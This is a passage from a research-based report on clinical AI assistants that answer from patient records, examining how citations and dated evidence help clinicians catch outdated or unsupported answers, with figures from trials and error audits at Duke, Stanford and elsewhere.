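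These figures are the closest available to r, the share of superseded answers for which a dated series would include the entry that overturned the answer, but they are probably too high.

Better record-keeping had a modest effect on answers. Compared with a version that stored every memory but never marked any as superseded, STAM scored between 0.8 and 3.2 points higher on four benchmarks. The comparison with simpler methods was mixed when GPT-5 wrote the answers:

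| Benchmark | Full record | Dense retrieval | STAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMemoryBench | 63.2 | 55.3 | 52.9 |
| MedLoCoMo | 42.5 | 32.6 | 36.9 |
| MIMIC-QA | 85.6 | 56.7 | 87.2 |
| ClinicalBench | 51.8 | 47.0 | 49.0 |

The benchmarks use different scores, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The full record did best on three of the four benchmarks. STAM led on the fourth, MIMIC-QA, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the 50 MedMemoryBench questions about updated facts, STAM scored 68% and the full record scored 66%, a difference of about one answer.

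STAM is at a disadvantage partly because it passes on so little of what it stores. When Haghifam and colleagues gave GPT-5 all the stored memories for MedMemoryBench, its score rose from 52.9 to 63.8, about the same as with the full record. Old facts were also useful, since GPT-5's score on MIMIC-QA fell from 85.3 to 53.5 without HISTORY. A system that deleted superseded facts would therefore answer fewer questions correctly and lose the evidence of what changed.

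### Giving the model the whole record

A developer might prefer to give the model the whole record if selecting evidence risks losing the decisive note. AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025) compared these two approaches in *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Medical Question Answering*, using four open-weight models and records from MIMIC.

The models usually did better with only the relevant types of note than with all the patient's notes. On open-ended questions about several discharge summaries, the best model scored 82.0 for correctness with the relevant notes and 75.5 with all of them. In multiple-choice tests, however, three of the four models did no better with only the relevant notes.

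A deployed system doesn't know in advance which notes are relevant, so the results for retrieval are more informative. For records of more than 8,000 tokens, giving a 32-billion-parameter model the 15 best fragments raised its score on the open-ended questions from 62.5 to 73.5, but lowered its multiple-choice accuracy from 89.8% to 81.0%. In a sample of answers that AlMannaa and colleagues read, retrieval tended to work better for specific details, while the full record tended to work better for questions about sequences of events. Evidence was mixed on whether the full record also helped models notice when information was absent. Models need to notice this when facts change, because an answer is current only if no later note changes it.

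All four models were small by current standards, and the GPT-5 results suggest that stronger models handle long records better. Chan and colleagues also found that using the full record scored higher than MedCache on two sets of clinical notes without added distractions (75.2% to 63.2% and 82.3% to 44.0%). When a record fits in the context window, a strong model may well answer more accurately from the full record than from a filtered version.

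Systems still need to select evidence. Some records are too long for a model to read in full, and in BRIE the most distant fact was 7.2 million tokens back. Even when a model can read the whole record, a doctor who wants to check the answer can't read 400 notes, so the system has to choose which lines to show.

### Changes that nobody wrote down

All these benchmarks treat the record as correct. Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Lost in transcription* by filming 135 surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals and comparing what people said with the notes of the rounds. Of 1,230 points that clinicians considered important to the patient's progress, the notes omitted 28.3% and recorded 4.1% incorrectly. In one round, a doctor recommended removing a urinary drain because of the risk of infection, but the note states that the catheter and drain are to stay in.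 A system that retrieved that note, dated it correctly and quoted it word for word would still give a wrong answer.

Some of the missing decisions may appear elsewhere in the record, for instance as orders, since Treloar and colleagues checked only the notes of the rounds. Other facts never reach the record. *Discrepancies in prescribed medications* (Bosch-Lenders, Stoffers and colleagues, 2026) used data from 2010 to 2012, when nurses visited older Dutch patients who took several drugs at home and asked what they were taking. Of these patients, 71.9% had at least one mismatch between their own account, their doctor's list and their pharmacy's list. In 32.4% of the mismatches, only the patient mentioned the drug, so a search of both lists would not have found it.

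Even then, a latest entry that is many months old gives the doctor a reason to ask the patient.

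## Experiments with clinicians who are shown sources

A date on an old entry helps only if the doctor looks at it and decides to ask about the entry. In several experiments, clinicians used AI tools that display their sources. They completed tasks faster with one of these tools, and they generally liked and trusted tools that showed where a statement came from. But none of the experiments with patient records measured whether the source text helped anyone notice an outdated answer.

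### Duke's trial of Scout

Scout is a language-model tool that Duke University's health system built to search a patient's record and answer questions or fill in forms. Each claim in its output has a citation that leads to an "evidence card" with the relevant passage from the record. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026) compared the tool with ordinary use of the record.

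Seven senior physicians, each from a different specialty, wrote tasks resembling routine work, such as preparing a cancer case for a group of specialists to discuss. Each also chose ten patient charts. The 20 participants included attending physicians, trainees, nurses and transplant coordinators, and each worked through ten charts, for 200 cases in all. In this crossover trial, each participant did five cases with Scout and five with the record alone, in random order, so fast readers contributed to both sides of the comparison.

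The physician who had written each task then scored the results from 0 to 10 without knowing which ones involved Scout.

| Measure | Difference with Scout | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 37.6% shorter | 31.1% to 43.5% shorter |
| Perceived workload (out of 100) | 8.7 points lower | 5.5 to 12.0 points lower |
| Accuracy (out of 10) | 0.20 points higher | 0.20 lower to 0.61 higher |
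| Completeness (out of 10) | 0.84 points higher | 0.44 to 1.24 higher |
| Relevance (out of 10) | 0.05 points higher | 0.33 lower to 0.43 higher |

Mean time per case fell from 9.67 to 6.03 minutes, including the time participants spent writing the request and waiting for the reply. These are geometric means, which are less affected by a few very long cases than ordinary averages are. Workload also fell, mostly because of lower mental demand, effort and time pressure. Frustration did not change significantly.

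Gao and colleagues also wanted to show that the faster work was no worse. They used a non-inferiority test because a small trial can easily miss a real difference in quality, so finding no significant difference would not have been enough. They decided in advance that the largest loss they would accept was 0.5 points. Scout would pass only if the whole confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, lay above −0.5. The interval for accuracy went down to −0.20, so Scout passed. If it had run from −0.60 to 1.00, the average difference would still have been 0.20, but Scout would have failed because the data would have been compatible with an unacceptable loss.

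The margin of 0.5 is half a step on the scoring scale. An accuracy score of 8 means the output has no clinically significant errors, and a 7 means it has one of moderate relevance. However, an average can hide rare errors that are much more serious. If one output in 20 lost four points because of a wrong dose and the rest stayed the same, mean accuracy would fall by only 0.2 points.

The trial doesn't show what the citations contributed, because Scout also searched the record and wrote the answers, and the comparison was with clinicians who had none of this help. If Scout had given the same answers without citations, participants might have finished even sooner because they had less to read, or taken longer because they had to search the record to check each claim. To find out, Duke would have to test Scout without citations.

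Gao and colleagues also asked participants to verify their work, either in Scout or in the record. Clinicians who are not reminded to do so may check less.

Participants rated their own performance 4.8 points worse (out of 100) with Scout, although the evaluators found no loss of quality. This result goes against the worry that citations make people overconfident. Gao and colleagues suggest that people who search for facts themselves become familiar with the source material and feel surer of the result. Participants also had little training with Scout, so their doubts might fade as they get used to it.

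### Better sources and more trust

Carl, Hetz and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution*, came closer to testing the effect of sources by comparing ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot they built for urology. UroBot puts references in the text of its answers, with previews of the source passages. In a randomized study, thirty urologists assessed the answers to ten cases of urological cancer.

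| Measure | UroBot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 73% | 50% |
| Source attribution | 74% | 30% |
| Verifiable sources | 84% | 35% |

The urologists also preferred UroBot when Carl and colleagues asked about trust, but they may have trusted it because it gave better recommendations. ChatGPT gave citations too, but 28% of them were outdated or did not exist, and 83% did not identify a specific section. The study therefore shows that urologists prefer a more accurate chatbot with good citations to a less accurate one with poor citations. It doesn't show how many wrong recommendations they caught because of the source previews.

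UroBot's sources were medical guidelines, whose publishers issue new editions. If a citation leads to the right section of the current edition, the reader has good reason to think that the recommendation is up to date. A patient's notes have no current edition, so a citation to the right line does not assure the reader that the information is up to date.

*Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of atomic fact-checking, which breaks an answer into individual claims so that each can be checked separately. The method increased clinicians' trust. The trial concerned recommendations for cancer care, a different task from establishing what a patient's notes say.

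More trust is a good result if the answers are right, but clinicians can gain confidence from information they have not really absorbed. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain (2024) showed physicians predictions from a machine-learning model alongside clinical trial data for 12 invented cases of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The physicians rated the model as more reliable after reading disclosures about its quality, but most could not describe the validation procedures that the disclosures explained. This is only indirect evidence about citations, because the disclosures were about a model, not a patient, but a citation could have the same effect if its presence reassures a doctor who never opens it.

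### Clicking on a sentence to see its source

Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, tested a display that makes sources very easy to open. Clicking on a sentence in a summary opens the original note beside it, with the matching sentence scrolled into view and highlighted. The 46 participants ranged from medical students to attending physicians. They tried the display in video sessions of about 30 minutes, using two synthetic patient charts, one covering several years of care.

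Participants gave the display an average of 86.25 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Asked how likely they were to recommend it, 22 gave a score of 9 or 10 and six gave 6 or lower. One participant said that seeing the exact line "makes it much easier to trust the summary".

Parambath and colleagues did not measure how quickly or accurately participants checked claims, and they state that the study cannot show whether the display helps clinicians find errors. The study also had no comparison group. All three researchers hold shares in the company that developed the display.

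The software picks the source sentence closest in meaning to the summary sentence, using the same basic technique as dense retrieval. If the similarity is at least 0.70, it marks the summary sentence as verified. This works poorly for facts that change. A summary sentence saying the patient takes 20 mg of lisinopril would closely match the May medication list, so the software would probably mark it as verified even though the drug was stopped in August. It might also mark a sentence as verified if it differed from the list only in the dose.

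Participants said they wanted to check only some statements, mainly those that were clinically important or unexpected. That is a sensible use of limited time, and it should work fairly well for unsupported claims that look odd, such as a diagnosis that doesn't fit the patient. Superseded facts are harder to catch this way because they were once true and usually fit the rest of the patient's history.

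### How often clinicians check

The best available figure for how often clinicians check a summary against a real record comes from a small study in Boston. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) asked eight physicians to answer 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. The physicians had the record for every patient and, for half the patients, also had a GPT-4o summary that ended with a list of the notes it drew on, with their types and dates.

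The summaries made no significant difference to speed or accuracy. Physicians took an average of 9.45 minutes per patient with a summary and 10.30 without one. They answered 86.7% of the questions correctly with a summary and 88.1% without one. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

For each question, the physicians reported whether they had consulted the record. When they had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions, but this varied by subject:

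| Subject of the question | Answered from the summary alone |
|---|---|
| Heart procedures | 82.7% |
| Heart valve disease | 82.7% |
| Dose of diuretic (a drug that removes excess fluid) | 51.7% |
| Reasons not to give an ACE inhibitor | 27.6% |

The physicians were more likely to open the record for a diuretic dose, which changes often, than for a past procedure. About half the time, they still accepted the dose in the summary without opening the record.

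The physicians were most cautious about ACE inhibitors, the class of drugs that includes lisinopril. Verma and colleagues suggest that it is easier to confirm that something is in the record than to trust that something missing from a summary is also missing from the record. The same difficulty arises with any answer that has to be current. In this case, most of the physicians seem to have recognized the problem and checked for themselves.

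The clinicians consulted the record for the remaining 30.5% of questions, but sometimes they may have been looking for information the summary lacked rather than checking the summary. The rate of deliberate checking was therefore probably lower. In the earlier calculation, a dated series was worse than a single line if clinicians read it less than 40% of the time, and 30.5% is below that threshold. But a series already on the screen takes much less effort to read than a patient's record, so clinicians would probably look at it more often.

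The study also can't show how often the physicians accepted an outdated dose. Verma and colleagues counted any diuretic dose as correct if it reached a minimum effective level, which an outdated dose could do.

Records of what clinicians click on would be more reliable than their own reports. Duke logs every Scout task and the citations in its response. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) used logs of 80,465 tasks over 11 months to study adoption, types of task and cost. Data on which evidence cards users opened, and for which kinds of claim, would show whether clinicians check changing facts more often than stable ones in everyday work.

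### What happens when the AI is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. To test for it, researchers have to give clinicians some wrong answers. Qazi and colleagues did this in a 2025 randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a model's output critically.

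Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

| Measure | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
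|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These figures are averages over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the group that received flawed advice must have scored about 28 points lower on reasoning in the other three.

Qazi and colleagues attribute the difference to automation bias, but some of it may have arisen because the comparison group received correct advice on all six cases. A physician who recognized the flawed advice and ignored it would still have had less help than someone in that group. A third group with no AI advice would have shown how much of the difference came from being misled. In any case, the course did not fully protect the physicians, even though it had taught them to question a model's answers.

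*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports both a benefit and a harm from the same kind of assistance. Average accuracy can therefore rise even while clinicians accept some errors they would not have made alone.

A related trial tests whether a behavioral nudge makes physicians more careful. According to its registration on Syfrah, a site that tracks clinical trials, physicians evaluate six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. One group also receives information about the model's baseline accuracy and a color-coded confidence signal for each case. The registration gives no results.

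A confidence signal could help clinicians who have time to check only a few answers by directing them to the ones that most need checking. For superseded facts, its value would depend on how the system calculates confidence. A model that never received the August note might report high confidence that the patient takes 20 mg of lisinopril, because all the notes it did receive would support that dose. A green signal beside that answer would make the error harder to catch.

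### Errors left in AI-drafted summaries

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) reports a test by physicians at NYU Langone Health in New York, using real patient records from 100 admissions. They compared the account of the hospital stay that the patient's physicians had written for the discharge summary with one that a language model drafted from the notes.

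Ten resident physicians edited both versions without being told which one was written by AI. They had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to improve each version. They changed 31.5% of the text in the AI versions and 44.8% in the physician-written versions. Two of eight attending physicians then compared each edited pair, for a total of 200 comparisons.

The reviewers considered the AI versions more complete but found more false or unsupported content in them. The physicians' version had less of this content in 52 comparisons and the AI version had less in 19, with no difference in the other 129. In 43 of the 52, the physicians' version was only slightly better. The researchers did not assess whether any of the errors could have harmed a patient.

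Automation bias could explain this pattern, because residents who trusted a well-written draft would change less and miss more errors. But the AI drafts may have contained more errors before editing, which the study did not count. Small and colleagues list automation bias as one of several possible explanations, along with the model's instructions and how the tool processed the notes.

The older models in the study could not process all the notes from a stay at once, so the tool summarized each note, combined these summaries by day and then summarized the differences between days. Small and colleagues report that this often led to mistakes in the order of events, and that newer models no longer need the workaround.

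The drafts in the study had no citations. NYU Langone and Epic, which makes the record system, have since linked the facts in each draft to the original notes. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, Small says the links let clinicians verify facts quickly and announces a randomized trial of note quality and charting time. To test the links, researchers could fairly easily repeat the original study with the same drafts, give the links to only half the residents, and count how many errors each group leaves after three minutes.

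Even with links, residents would probably not be able to remove every error. In a study reported in Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026), researchers planted errors in simulated discharge summaries. Oncology specialists found an average of 47.8% of them, compared with 97.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The earlier comparison of displays assumed that readers notice every error the screen reveals. If they noticed only 47.8%, they would catch about one of the six errors in that example with a single cited line, and about 2.4 with a dated series missing one entry. The series would still be better if clinicians read it as carefully as they read a single line. The Gemini result also suggests using a second model to look for conflicts between an answer and the record, and showing the clinician any it finds. Planted errors may be easier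 for a model to spot than a fact that went out of date in another note, so this use of a second model would need its own test.

### Whether evidence improves checking

The experiments give some reason to think sources help. Duke's participants saved more than a third of their time while maintaining the quality of their work, and the urologists found UroBot's sources much easier to verify than ChatGPT's. But the Boston physicians answered most questions without opening the record, and Hussain's physicians gained confidence from disclosures they could not describe. Citations may improve checking when clinicians use them and otherwise only raise confidence.

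A larger trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, is unlikely to settle the matter. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes a 90-day comparison in which 284 outpatient clinicians either receive AI summaries of patients' charts or continue as usual. The main outcome is how demanding clinicians find their work. Other outcomes include time spent in the record, satisfaction and patients' experience, but none measures errors. The trial started in February 2026 and has passed its expected completion date, according to Syfrah, but UCLA still lists it as in progress. Its results could show whether summaries reduce workload, but not whether clinicians notice when a summary is out of date.

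Ratings of trust cannot settle it either, because a good display should make clinicians more willing to accept right answers and less willing to accept wrong ones. The following figures are invented:

| Display | Right answers accepted | Superseded answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 80% | 50% |
| One cited line | 95% | 70% |
| Dated series | 95% | 20% |

Clinicians in this example would probably say that they trust an answer shown with the single line more than a bare answer. They would rightly accept more of the correct answers, but they would also accept more of the outdated ones. Only an experiment that includes both right and wrong answers can distinguish the effect of showing the single line from that of showing the series.

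### An experiment that would tell

Such an experiment would keep the answers the same and change only the evidence:

1. Researchers collect questions about real patient records and a system's answers to them. Physicians read the full records to determine which answers are right, which are unsupported and which rest on superseded lines.
2. The researchers prepare each answer as a bare answer, with one cited line, and with a dated series. For superseded answers, they make two versions of the series, one with the entry that overturns the answer and one without it.
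3. Each clinician sees a random mixture of displays and never sees the same answer twice. The full record is always available.
4. The clinician accepts or corrects each answer and rates their confidence in it. Software records the time taken and which sources the clinician opens.

The experiments could use real answers instead of artificial ones. Duke's reviewers found a few claims in Scout's output that relied on outdated notes, and researchers could collect similar errors from other systems.

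If clinicians reject more unsupported answers when they see one cited line than when they see none, the citation helps them check. If they reject more superseded answers with the complete series than with one line, that directly supports showing longitudinal evidence. The incomplete series tests whether several consistent but outdated lines reassure clinicians who would otherwise have searched the record. The experiment also needs correct answers, because a display that made clinicians reject every answer would catch all the errors without being useful.

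The experiment would not have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rejection rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each display needs approximately this many judgments:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If clinicians reject 50% of superseded answers when they see one line and 70% when they see the series, then n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.21) / 0.04, or about 90 judgments per display. If each clinician judged four superseded answers in each of the four displays, 23 clinicians would be enough, though the real number would be somewhat higher because judgments by the same person tend to be similar. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians for their trial.

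Making the errors realistically rare would be harder. Each clinician would judge 16 superseded answers. If these made up 4% of all answers, as in the earlier example, each clinician would have to judge 400 answers, which would take nearly seven hours at a minute each. Including more errors would save time, but clinicians who find a mistake in every third answer will soon start to check everything. Spreading the 400 answers over several weeks of short sessions would be better, and would also let researchers see whether clinicians stop opening the evidence after a long run of correct answers.

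## Errors observed in hospital systems that answer from the record

Researchers who want real errors for such an experiment could start with the systems that hospitals already use. Stanford found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary from its record assistant, ChatEHR. At Duke, reviewers manually checked 187 claims from Scout and found four that were wrong, including at least one that newer notes contradicted. Both hospitals relied mainly on software to find the errors, which is better at spotting invented facts than outdated ones.

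### How ChatEHR reads a record

Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, describe how Stanford built ChatEHR after an earlier chat tool proved awkward because staff had to copy and paste text from the record. ChatEHR opens as a tab inside the record system:

1. The user chooses which types of data to load, such as notes or medication orders, and from what period.
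2. The software gathers those entries, which can include records from other hospitals.
3. It chooses a language model according to the length of the text. If the text exceeds the model's context window, the software splits it, has the model process the parts separately and combines the results.
4. The model answers under instructions to use only facts from the loaded text. If it can't find the answer, it should tell the user that the information may be missing or may fall outside the chosen period.

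This lets ChatEHR work with records of up to 20 million tokens, but the first step can exclude a note that records a change. Suppose the lisinopril record contains the copied list from September, and on October 1 the doctor loads only the past month. The model finds "20 mg" in the September note but does not receive the August note saying the drug was stopped. Because it has found an answer, its instructions do not tell it to mention the chosen period. Loading medication orders without clinic notes could have the same effect, and only a third of sessions used every available type of data.

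Stanford opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in September 2025. In the first three months, 1,075 people completed the training and became regular users, and the system handled 23,000 sessions. The heaviest use came from diagnostic radiology and infectious diseases. About three-quarters of sessions were a single exchange.

Question answering made up 42.3% of queries and summarization 30.6%. These labels depend on wording, so "What is this patient's medical history?" counted as question answering though the user presumably wanted a summary. Two clinicians who reviewed a sample agreed with an average of 69.5% of the labels, so the split is approximate. Usage has since grown considerably, and Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*, a page from the Stanford group behind the system, reports more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions as of July 2026.

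### Unsupported claims in ChatEHR's summaries

Shah and colleagues used software to check summaries from one month of the pilot and from a 10% sample of conversations after the launch. The table gives the average number of unsupported claims per summary.

| Period | Summaries | Absent from the record | Contradicted by the record | Total | Summaries with one or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 447 | 0.74 | 1.75 | 2.49 | 44% |
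| September to December 2025 | 719 | 0.73 | 1.60 | 2.33 | 50% |

The errors were unevenly spread. Since about half of the later summaries had at most one unsupported claim, the other half must have averaged at least 3.7. The analysis doesn't give the number of claims in each summary, so it can't show what share of claims were unsupported.

It also covers only summaries, so the error rate for ordinary questions is unknown. Users' ratings are only indirect evidence of it. Among rated responses to requests for a patient's clinical history, users approved of 77.3% when they phrased the request as a question and 67.3% when they asked for a summary. But only about 5% of users gave any feedback.

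About 69% of the unsupported claims in the later sample contradicted the record. A citation should help readers catch many of these errors, such as a laboratory value given as 5.0 in a summary but 3.5 in the record. An invented procedure has no source to cite, so a missing citation would be the warning sign.

A manual review of errors from the pilot found mostly four kinds: the wrong order of events, confused numbers, actions attributed to the wrong person, and mistaken inferences about the plan of care. A reader can often correct a number from one cited line but needs the dates of both events to check their order, so this finding gives some support to showing longitudinal evidence. The review doesn't give a count for each kind of error, so it's hard to judge how strong that support is.

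ChatEHR's users probably had no citations of either sort. Citations were in development in June 2025, according to Stanford (2025), and Shah and colleagues still described them as a planned enhancement in 2026. The plan is to link each fact to its exact location in the record. Shah Lab's page, updated in August 2026, describes the interface without mentioning citations. They may have been added without a change to that description, but no published account confirms this.

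### How software checks a claim

Stanford's error counts come from an adapted version of VeriFact, a method for comparing text about a patient with that patient's notes. As Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe it, the original method has three steps:

1. Software splits the text into sentences, or a language model splits it into single claims. The patient's notes go through the same process.
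2. For each claim, the software retrieves the most relevant statements from the notes, up to 50 in the best-performing versions.
3. A language model judges whether those statements support the claim, fail to support it or do not address it, and gives a reason.

In one example, a summary attributed a patient's intubation to worsening septic shock. VeriFact rejected the claim because nurses had written in their notes that the intubation was for a procedure.

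Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on 13,290 statements about 100 patients from MIMIC-III. Three clinicians judged each statement, and the researchers combined their judgments into a reference label. For summaries written by a language model, the results were:

| Unit checked | VeriFact's best agreement with the reference | Clinicians' agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 92.7% | 84.7% |
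| Single claim | 88.8% | 88.5% |

Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, but the two columns compare VeriFact with the reference and clinicians with each other. The reference combines several judgments, which removes some individual mistakes, so a single clinician would probably agree with it more often than with a colleague. Most of the statements were also easy, because the notes clearly supported them. For individual claims that at least one clinician labeled as not supported, agreement among the clinicians was only 34.0%. Part of that drop is inevitable, since this subset excludes every claim that all three accepted, but it shows that the reference is least certain for the claims that matter most.

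VeriFact checks whether a claim is supported, but a supported claim can be out of date. Chung and colleagues warn that an error can remain in an old note after a clinician corrects it in a newer one, and that VeriFact may retrieve the old note and treat it as true. In the lisinopril example, VeriFact would probably retrieve the May medication list and accept the claim that the patient takes 20 mg.

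The software can give the judging model the date of each retrieved statement, so the model could in principle identify the August note as the later one. But VeriFact did no better when the statements were in date order than when they were in order of relevance, which Chung and colleagues take as a sign that the model made little use of timing. VeriFact also cannot detect omissions, because it checks only the claims that a text makes. A summary that gave the May dose as history and left out the August stop could pass with no errors flagged.

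Stanford's version differs enough that the published agreement figures don't apply to it. It cuts both the summary and the record into overlapping pieces of 500 characters, retrieves up to 200 pieces of the record for each piece of the summary, and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The judge's instructions are to accept facts that the source states and reject facts that it contradicts. They don't cover facts that an old note states and a newer note contradicts, so the figure of 2.33 may leave out some superseded facts.

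The split between absent and contradicted claims is less certain than their combined total. The original VeriFact was poor at distinguishing claims the notes did not address from claims they addressed but did not support, and Stanford's version has to make a similar distinction.

### Checking Scout's claims by hand

Duke researchers used another adaptation of VeriFact to check Scout's outputs from the 70 patient cases in the randomized trial, then compared some of the results with the patients' charts. Duke also ran a pilot in everyday care, in which 213 users submitted 6,641 queries between September 22 and December 31, 2025. The error analysis did not include those queries, but they show what clinicians ask such a system.

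Gao and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to sort the pilot queries into overlapping categories. Of these queries, 54% were for summaries or broad chart review, 31% were quick searches for particular facts, and 21% concerned patterns over time, such as how a disease had progressed or responded to treatment.

In the 70 trial outputs, GPT-4.1 flagged 51 claims as unsupported, or 0.73 per output, and it flagged none in 47 of the outputs. ChatEHR's average was more than three times as high, but this doesn't show that Scout's citations prevented errors. The tasks and judging models were different, and Duke's method could check claims twice. It first compared a group of claims with the passages Scout had cited. If any claim failed, it repeated the comparison with the full text of the relevant documents.

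Gao and colleagues checked every claim in five of the outputs by hand:

| Software's verdict | Claims | Result of the manual check |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 170 | All 170 supported |
| Unsupported | 17 | 11 supported, 2 correct but without the right citation, 4 wrong |

In most of the four wrong claims, Scout either used outdated information that newer notes contradicted or misclassified symptoms in a list. The reviewers found no claim that Scout had invented without any related text in the chart.

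Most of the alarms were false. In several cases the judge missed evidence that Scout had cited correctly, and in others it marked a fair paraphrase as an error. It also flagged missing details that the task didn't require. One explanation listed a patient's gum disease among the conditions the judge could not verify in detail, then stated that the problem list confirmed it.

If false alarms were equally common at Stanford, only 6 in 17 flagged claims would be unsupported, or about 0.8 per summary instead of 2.33. This is a rough estimate at best, because the false-alarm rate comes from 17 claims and a different judging model.

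The five outputs also seem to have been unusual, since they made up 7% of the 70 outputs but contained a third of the flagged claims. The four wrong claims are 2.1% of the 187 the reviewers checked, and the rate across all 70 outputs was probably lower.

Even so, the review provides some evidence about how many wrong answers are superseded and how many were never supported, which the earlier comparison of displays had to assume. If each of the two main kinds occurred at least once, between one and three of the four errors were superseded facts. A citation to the older note would not necessarily have exposed them.

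Duke's software can miss errors of this kind because it accepts a group of claims if the cited passages support them, without looking at newer notes. It did flag the outdated information in these five outputs, and the reviewers found no errors in a sample of 170 claims it had accepted. But a sample of that size cannot rule out a miss rate of nearly 2%, at which the software would have missed about as many errors as it caught.

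### Sources in commercial products

Hospitals can also buy record assistants. Epic, the leading vendor of record systems in the United States, sells separate tools for different tasks and roles, according to Shah and colleagues. One writes end-of-shift notes for nurses, and another prepares clinicians for outpatient visits. At least one of these tools leads readers to the original notes, through links that Epic and NYU Langone added to drafts of hospital-course summaries.

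In September 2026, OpenAI released a connection between Epic and ChatGPT for Healthcare. Its suggested questions include what has changed since the last visit and whether there have been medication changes, so the product is meant for questions where superseded facts cause errors. In *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ChatGPT "points back to supporting chart information", but does not specify whether that means a sentence, a whole note or a series of dated entries.

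OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* tells users to review the source record and the relevant dates before relying on a response. That is sound advice, but the clinician still has to find out whether a later entry has changed the answer.

Physicians who evaluated the product for OpenAI gave 4,363 ratings across 27 clinical uses, and all but about 39 (99.1%) were "safe". The announcement does not report how often responses contained outdated facts. An outdated fact would not necessarily make a response unsafe, since an old vitamin dose, for example, might do no harm.

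Other products have no connection to the record. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), a report by the US Department of Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), examined Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat and the department's own VA GPT. Staff give these general-purpose tools clinical information and an instruction. The tools cannot look for a later entry that the user left out, and any citation to the patient's notes could lead only to the text the user supplied.

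### Errors that nobody reports

VA OIG also looked for harm by searching the department's patient-safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence that the tools are safe, because the system had no category for AI and VA could not identify which records staff had written with AI. The AI lead at VA's National Center for Patient Safety told the inspectors that a safety manager might file an incident according to what happened to the patient, without identifying AI's role.

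VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and did not require the safeguards that the department applies to an AI tool that drafts notes from recorded visits. The inspectors rejected the comparison because the chat tools write new text from sources instead of leading users to them, as a search engine does. VA has since agreed to review the safeguards and plans to add an AI category to its safety reports. It aims to carry out the inspectors' recommendations by April 2027.

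The missing labels could also affect later answers. Of 135 instructions that VA staff shared with one another, 56 were for writing clinical notes. If a draft repeats an old dose and a clinician signs it, the dose gets a new date, as it does with copy-forward. Anyone who later reads a citation to that note would be unable to tell that a language model had written it.

Error counts like Stanford's and Duke's don't cover omissions either, and these may be common. VA OIG cites a study of AI-written clinical notes that found a hallucination rate of 1.5% and an omission rate of 3.5%. The study classed 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions as major.

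Hospitals can ask users to report problems, but few users do, and they can report only the errors they notice. Scout's pilot users rated only 4.2% of their interactions. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describe an assistant at a European university hospital that 1,028 people used for 14,910 conversations over five months. Feedback declined after the assistant moved from a one-month pilot into routine use, and Griot et al. recommend automated monitoring to compensate.

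The benefits are just as hard to count. One ChatEHR user described a lymph node biopsy in which almost 70 stains had failed to identify the type of cancer. ChatEHR found a diagnosis from outside Stanford, and specialists then reached a definitive one. The case is known only because the user described it. A prevented mistake would not appear in any of these counts if, for example, a doctor opened a citation, saw that a colleague had stopped the drug mentioned in the answer, and disregarded the answer.

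Shah and colleagues expect users to check AI-generated text less as they get used to it, and recommend that hospitals track how often users open source documents. These logs would need careful interpretation because clinicians may open sources mainly when an answer already looks doubtful. The answers they check could then contain more errors than the ones they accept without checking, even if the sources help them catch mistakes.

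## What regulators require a clinician to be able to check

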